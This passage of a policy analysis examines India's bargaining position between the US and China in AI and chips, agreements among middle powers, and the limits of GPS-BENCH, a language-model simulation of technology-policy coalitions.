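The tariffs took effect in all 27 countries anyway, because only a large majority could have blocked them. The EU can act as one on trade and product rules even when its members disagree, because they have given it the legal power to do so. It has no such power over ASML's export licences, so in this contest it works better as a common market than as a bloc.

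### India's bargaining position

Rhodium Group argues that India can no longer be non-aligned. In its view, a country that hosts foreign computing power, uses foreign models and earns money by installing them for companies abroad can't be neutral.

The BIS rule on remote access supports this argument, because it limits which customers Indian data centres can serve even though India had no part in adopting it. India has also signed both Pax Silica declarations and stayed out of an organisation that China hosts and Pakistan helped found.

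India is a swing state whose support both sides want, so it can still bargain over how closely it cooperates. Rhodium partly agrees, since it expects India's alignment to depend on what Washington offers. India wants reliable access to frontier models, stable tariffs and a role in allied manufacturing. It joined Pax Silica in the same month that Washington announced a deal to cut tariffs on Indian goods from 50% to 18%, which is consistent with a bargain but doesn't prove that the two were linked.

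Washington has reasons to offer India something in return for its support. Rhodium points out that no other partner can offer the United States as much potential production and as large a market, both of which it needs to compete with China's scale. Indian IT companies could also sell American AI in countries where American companies have little presence.

But a swing state has leverage only if it could plausibly switch sides. India could use more Chinese models, which Rhodium considers attractive to India because it has struggled to build frontier models from scratch. It couldn't replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, since Huawei can't meet demand in China. Indian factories also depend on Chinese materials and parts, and Rhodium says Beijing is obstructing India's efforts to take over some of China's manufacturing. India's threat to turn to China is therefore credible for models but weak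 for hardware. India can bargain more effectively by delaying approvals, changing the terms for data centres or requiring companies to keep data in India, because it doesn't need China's help to do so.

The results so far are modest. Even after Washington's promise of continued access, India was still waiting for Mythos in early July.

### Agreements among middle powers

Middle powers can reduce their dependence on the United States and China by working together. The EU and India agreed in 2023 to cooperate on semiconductors and concluded negotiations on a free-trade agreement in January 2026. India, Australia and Canada announced a technology partnership in November 2025 that covers AI and critical minerals. More concretely, the United Arab Emirates is financing a supercomputer in India.

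These agreements are closer to insurance than to a third bloc. They could help with minerals, skilled workers and markets, but they don't provide an alternative to Nvidia's chips or to American and Chinese frontier models. Even the supercomputer will use American processors. Together, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea could threaten American companies' supply of lithography machines, chemicals and memory. But they rely on the United States for defence, and none of the agreements commits its members to retaliate if Washington cuts one of them off.

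### A simulation of coalitions

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate 13 participants in technology policy, such as the US government and American chipmakers. The study gave the models dated public records of how each participant had behaved, then let them propose joint actions. None of the 77 coalitions they formed linked the American and Chinese sides. When the study told the models to link the two sides, 37 of 72 coalitions did.

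This is weak evidence for two blocs. One instruction raised the share of coalitions across the line from zero to 51%, and Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction itself. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about rivalry between the United States and China, so they may be reproducing that text. The 77 coalitions are not independent tests, because they involve the same 13 participants. Public records capture speeches and lobbying better than private negotiations, where a deal between rivals would probably begin.

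The simulation can also predict the wrong kind of agreement. In another test, the models playing Nvidia and Microsoft each chose the other as a partner for an American research-computing programme. In reality, both companies contributed, but each made its own commitments to the government, as did four other firms.

Real companies and governments regularly make deals with the other bloc. Nvidia has sold licensed chips to Chinese companies, and Oracle runs a large cluster for ByteDance. A simulation without such deals leaves out some of the most important transactions in the AI supply chain.
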